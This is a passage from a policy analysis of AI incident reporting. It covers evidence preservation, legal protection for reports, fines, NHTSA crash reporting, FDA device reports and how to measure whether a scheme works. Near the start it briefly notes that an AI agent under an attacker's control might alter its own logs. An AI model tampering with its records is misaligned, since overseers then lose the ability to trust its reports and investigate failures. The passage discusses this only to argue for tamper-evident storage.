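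Logs can also be false, because an agent under an attacker's control might alter its own records. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want storage that reveals or resists tampering. They also describe the risk that someone attacks a company mainly to make it disclose secrets in the report that follows. This is another reason for companies to keep the full logs themselves and send only what the authority needs.

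### Restoring service without destroying evidence

The quickest ways to restore a service are often the most damaging to an investigation. Restarting the server, loading an older version or clearing the agent's memory erases the faulty state that investigators need to examine.

Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act, mentioned earlier, requires a provider to tell the authorities before any "investigation which involves altering the AI system". Read literally, this applies only to investigations, not to repairs, and the same paragraph even requires corrective action without delay.

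In its draft, the Commission interprets the rule more broadly, as covering any change that could harm the authority's assessment. Its examples include updates, overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools and modifying log files. But the rule does not bind operators, who often restart the machine themselves.

No rule should require an operator to leave people in danger to preserve evidence. If a waterworks spends 20 minutes copying files while 50,000 households have no safe water, the delay alone adds about 16,700 household-hours of lost service, well above the 10,000 suggested earlier as a reporting threshold. The copying therefore has to happen automatically, before anything goes wrong. The operator can then restore the service on a second machine and leave the faulty one disconnected but intact.

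The bank's staff saved the model's inputs, scores and logs on Monday and removed the last altered file on Wednesday. If nobody kept a copy of that file, investigators could see what the model did but not how the intruder had changed it.

An operator that uses a model in a supplier's cloud cannot copy the model, so its contract should require the supplier to preserve the exact version when the operator reports an incident, even if the supplier had planned to retire that version. The draft would also require providers to answer an authority's questions within 24 hours, which is only useful if they still have the information they need to answer.

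### Protecting candid reports

A company's lawyer who reads a draft report will look for sentences that a claimant could quote in court. Unless the law limits how others can use the report, the lawyer will probably remove the speculation about causes that other operators most need.

The US has three overlapping protections, all designed for security information.

| Law or programme | What it protects | Main limits |
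|---|---|---|
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme | Information that companies volunteer. The public cannot obtain it through records requests, and regulators and civil claimants cannot use it directly | The company must request protection, and the same facts from another source remain usable |
| CIRCIA | Reports to CISA. They are exempt from records requests, and courts cannot admit the reports, or drafts written only to prepare them, as evidence | It awaits CISA's final rule, and the underlying logs and emails remain available to courts |
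| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Companies that share information about cyber threats with each other or the government, against lawsuits and competition claims | It covers threats and security weaknesses, so it would not usually cover a model that has drifted |

A power company that voluntarily reports an incident to CISA today can ask for PCII protection. Once the CIRCIA rule applies, mandatory reports will get similar protection under that law. A hospital that wants to tell other hospitals about a triage tool's mistakes would get little protection from either if no attacker or security flaw is involved. Legislators who want reports of such malfunctions would have to extend the protection to cover them.

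The 2015 law is also due to expire in December 2026. Congress let it lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that three dozen business groups, some from critical sectors, have asked Congress to renew it for another ten years.

The opposition has mostly concerned online speech and privacy rather than infrastructure. In 2025 Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible, resisted a simple renewal because he wanted limits on CISA's involvement with online speech. Privacy groups had opposed the law when Congress passed it, fearing that companies would hand customers' personal data to intelligence agencies. That concern is a good reason to make companies remove personal data before they share anything, which the law already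 does to some extent, but a weaker reason to let the protection lapse. Without the protection, security teams would have to consult a lawyer about every warning, so they would send fewer warnings and send them later.

Europe relies more on reassurance. According to act legal, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident involving a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. This statement helps with public relations, but it does not stop a claimant from using the report's contents.

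Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation as a better model. Its reporting regulation covers both mandatory and voluntary reports, removes names from them, and applies a "just culture", in which staff are not punished for honest mistakes but remain answerable for gross negligence. They suggest a similar approach for Article 73. The parallel is imperfect because just culture mainly protects individual employees, while Article 73 puts the reporting duty on companies.

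The objection to all these protections is that they can hide fault. A patient harmed by a triage tool may need the hospital's report to prove that the hospital already knew about the problem. A regulator that cannot use a report's contents may be unable to act even when a company reports the same fault repeatedly. If protection covered every document attached to a report, companies would have a reason to attach embarrassing documents just to protect them.

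CIRCIA partly addresses this by protecting the report while leaving the underlying facts open to courts and regulators. But no one can ask for those facts without knowing they exist. A hospital should therefore have to send affected patients a separate notice of an incident, which they can use in court. The law could also withdraw protection from a company that knowingly left a reported fault unrepaired. Neither change would discourage a first, honest report.

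### Penalties for silence

Protection makes reporting cheaper, but a company may still prefer to say nothing. If reporting would cost it *C* in staff time, claims and lost business, and the chance that the authority discovers an unreported incident is *p*, a fine *F* outweighs the temptation only when

*p* × *F* > *C*.

If reporting an incident costs an operator €200,000 and an unreported incident has a 5% chance of being discovered, the fine must exceed €4 million for reporting to be cheaper on average. If the authority can raise that chance to 20%, a fine of just over €1 million is enough. Checking operators' reports against providers' reports and patients' complaints may therefore encourage more reporting than raising the maximum fine.

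Under CIRCIA, if CISA believes a company has failed to report, it can ask for the information and, after 72 hours without an adequate answer, issue a subpoena. A company that ignores the subpoena can face contempt of court. CISA may also pass what it learns from a subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, so a company that fails to report risks losing the protection that a prompt report would have given it.

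The US road safety agency, NHTSA, can impose larger fines for unreported crashes of automated vehicles. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives a maximum of $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the maximum daily rate, fines for one unreported crash would take more than 13 years to reach that limit, but fines for 50 would reach it in 100 days.

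NHTSA has penalised an incomplete report as well as failures to report. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty, and to a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. These sums were small for a company owned by General Motors. Losing its California permits after the crash probably hurt Cruise far more, which suggests that the power to suspend a service can matter more than a fine.

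### The American scheme for automated driving

That reporting duty comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency first issued in 2021 and has amended three times. The order is one of the few mandatory schemes with several years of public data on systems that use AI. It binds only the manufacturers, developers and operators that NHTSA names in it.

It distinguishes automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving under at least some conditions, from "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a driver stays fully engaged. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

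| Deadline | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, a deployed airbag, a towed vehicle, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, except for towed vehicles |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000, and some with less | None |

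Several of these choices would suit other critical sectors. Staff can check whether an airbag opened without judging how serious the crash was. An allegation is enough to start the five-day reporting period, so a company cannot wait until it has verified a complaint. No one has to show that the automation caused the crash. A water regulator could similarly ask for a report of every loss of supply that occurred while an AI system controlled the pumps.

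The exception for minor damage is useful too. It includes crashes that involve only the automated vehicle, such as a slow collision with a gate. In 2025, a series of collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of them disastrous, revealed a fault in the software of Waymo's driverless taxis, and the company recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles.

The 2025 amendment reduced the burden on companies. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency also introduced the $1,000 threshold, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information, and dropped scheduled updates and empty monthly reports. Most of these changes removed paperwork of little value. The longer deadline is harder to defend if the aim is to warn other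 operators, but NHTSA mainly uses the reports to find defects, and five days is soon enough for that.

The amendment also makes the figures harder to compare over time. A Level 2 crash no longer has to be reported if the only listed outcome was that a vehicle needed towing. A fall in reports after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules, safer cars or both.

Crash totals depend on which systems a study covers and whether it removes duplicate reports. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) covers both levels and uses a dataset of 2,703 records up to July 2024. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) started with 2,295 reports on automated driving alone, from July 2021 to June 2025, and reduced them to 1,520 separate incidents by matching details such as the time, the vehicles' movements and the injuries. Counting each report as a separate crash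 would have overstated the total by about half.

Comparing companies is harder still, because the order does not require them to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Take two invented companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 100 | 20 |
| Distance | 50 million miles | 4 million miles |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |
| Share of crashes the company learns about | 100% | 40% |
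| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 12.5 |

Company A reports five times as many crashes as Company B, but B's cars crash more than six times as often per mile. The fourth row reflects a problem NHTSA describes with Level 2 cars, most of which are privately owned. Some send little data to the manufacturer, which may never hear of a crash unless the owner complains. A manufacturer with better sensors and data links can look more dangerous because it learns of more incidents, like the hospital with the most attentive pharmacists.

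First reports can also be wrong or incomplete. A company must send an update if it receives new information, but it does not have to look for any. Some companies have also confused the two categories of system. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the order is valuable for monitoring incidents, but that comparing safety requires additional evidence, especially about exposure.

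Researchers have tried to supply that evidence. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the order's reports with NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes, and Waymo's researchers have compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with human benchmarks. Such work depends on companies choosing to publish their mileage. A regulator designing a new scheme could avoid this problem by requiring quarterly usage figures, such as the number of patients a tool ranked or the hours it controlled a plant.

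Confidentiality has also limited the data. NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. These are among the most useful fields for understanding a failure. Tesla has long kept its written accounts out of the public files.

The order runs until April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a plan to make it permanent.

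### Adverse events with AI medical devices

The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, has a much older scheme that was not designed for AI. Device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again, so the scheme covers some near misses. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

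*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) matched devices with AI functions against MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. The final dataset linked 823 devices to only 943 reports. Nearly all of those reports concerned a handful of products, so most of the devices had none.

The low number of reports for most AI devices is weak evidence that they are very safe. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI tool's reading will usually correct it without filing a report. If the radiologist does not notice the mistake, nobody may ever connect a missed tumour with the software. The few products with many reports may have had obvious faults, many users or a manufacturer that was conscientious about reporting.

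Many records also lacked basic facts about the event or the person who reported it. The form sorts events into deaths, injuries and malfunctions. These categories suit a pump that stops, but work much less well for a model whose accuracy declines as hospitals change their scanners, or one that works badly for a group of patients who were rare in its training data. In such cases, there may be no single output that looks like a malfunction.

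A report about an AI device may not concern its AI. For example, a complaint about a blood glucose monitor may be about a faulty test strip. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on AI devices and judged that 108 (about 25%) might involve the AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information for even specialists to tell whether the AI was involved, which is the first thing an AI regulator would ask.

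The driving scheme avoids this because its form includes a question about which automated system was in use, like the AI question suggested earlier for CISA's form. But people rarely report errors they cannot see, and such a question would not change that. For medical devices, the FDA would also need manufacturers to compare their models' outputs with later diagnoses and report the results regularly, whether or not anyone had complained.

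### How many governments publish records

Few countries have anything comparable for AI as a whole. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries, including the US, the UK, China, India, France and Germany, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. Only about a quarter reached the top two of five tiers for incident reporting. To reach those tiers, a country needed an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and published records showing that officials had received or handled specific cases since 2024.

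The share of governments that publish such records may be higher, because a country that does so without a legal duty falls into a lower tier. However, the test requires only evidence of particular cases, not a complete or regular dataset. General cybersecurity rules do not count, so a government that publishes reports of cyberattacks gets no credit for those that involved AI. The assessors also treated a lack of public evidence as a "no", which may be unfair to governments that handle incidents confidentially.

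About two-thirds of the countries in the assessment had stable arrangements for identifying and monitoring AI risks. Around 40% had them for emergency response and review afterwards, and fewer than 30% had them for sharing warnings and running exercises across borders. Governments seem to find it easier to publish a risk assessment than to show what they did about an incident.

### Measuring whether a scheme works

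The number of reports is a poor measure of a scheme's success because it can rise when AI becomes more dangerous, when more people use AI, or when reporters begin to trust the scheme. An authority should instead measure what share of incidents it hears about, how quickly it warns people, and whether anyone fixes the reported faults.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
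| Share of events reported | Separate events reported ÷ estimated total | The estimate may be too low |
| Usable reports | Share that identify the product and version | Reporters may guess to complete the form |
| Time to warning | Median time from detection to the moment other operators receive a warning | Vague warnings are quick to write |
| Reach | Share of exposed operators that confirm they received it | A confirmation does not mean that anyone acted |
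| Fixes made | Share of exposed operators with a tested repair after 30 days | Some faults take longer to repair safely |
| Repeat failures | Incidents with a cause that the authority had already warned about | Better reporting also raises the number |

The first measure looks impossible, since nobody can count events that went unreported. But if hospitals and providers report separately, the overlap between them gives an estimate. Say hospitals report 60 events in a year, providers report 50, and 20 appear in both sets. Providers caught 20 of the hospitals' 60, or one in three, so their own 50 reports should represent about a third of all events:

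60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150.

Together they reported 90 separate events, or 60% of the estimated total. The method assumes that the two report independently, but both are more likely to report a serious event. This increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low, so the authority should treat 60% as an upper limit on the share reported.

Time to warning is most useful when the authority measures each stage separately. In the Monterrey case, roughly ten weeks of the four-month delay came after researchers had recovered the intruder's files. A reporting scheme could shorten those ten weeks, but the earlier delay depended on how well the utility and the model developers monitored their own systems.

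An authority with few real incidents can measure the same thing in an exercise. The World Internet Conference's assessment cites a World Health Organization exercise, run in April 2026, to test how information moved between countries in a disease outbreak. A water regulator could ask one utility to file an invented report on a Saturday night, then record when the other utilities received the warning and how many could say which software version they were running.

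Fixes are the measure closest to the scheme's purpose, but authorities neglect them most easily because the report is closed by the time the repair is due. A month later, the supervisor in the bank's case should ask each of the supplier's customers whether it now tests updates before using them. If most have changed nothing, they received the warning without learning from it.
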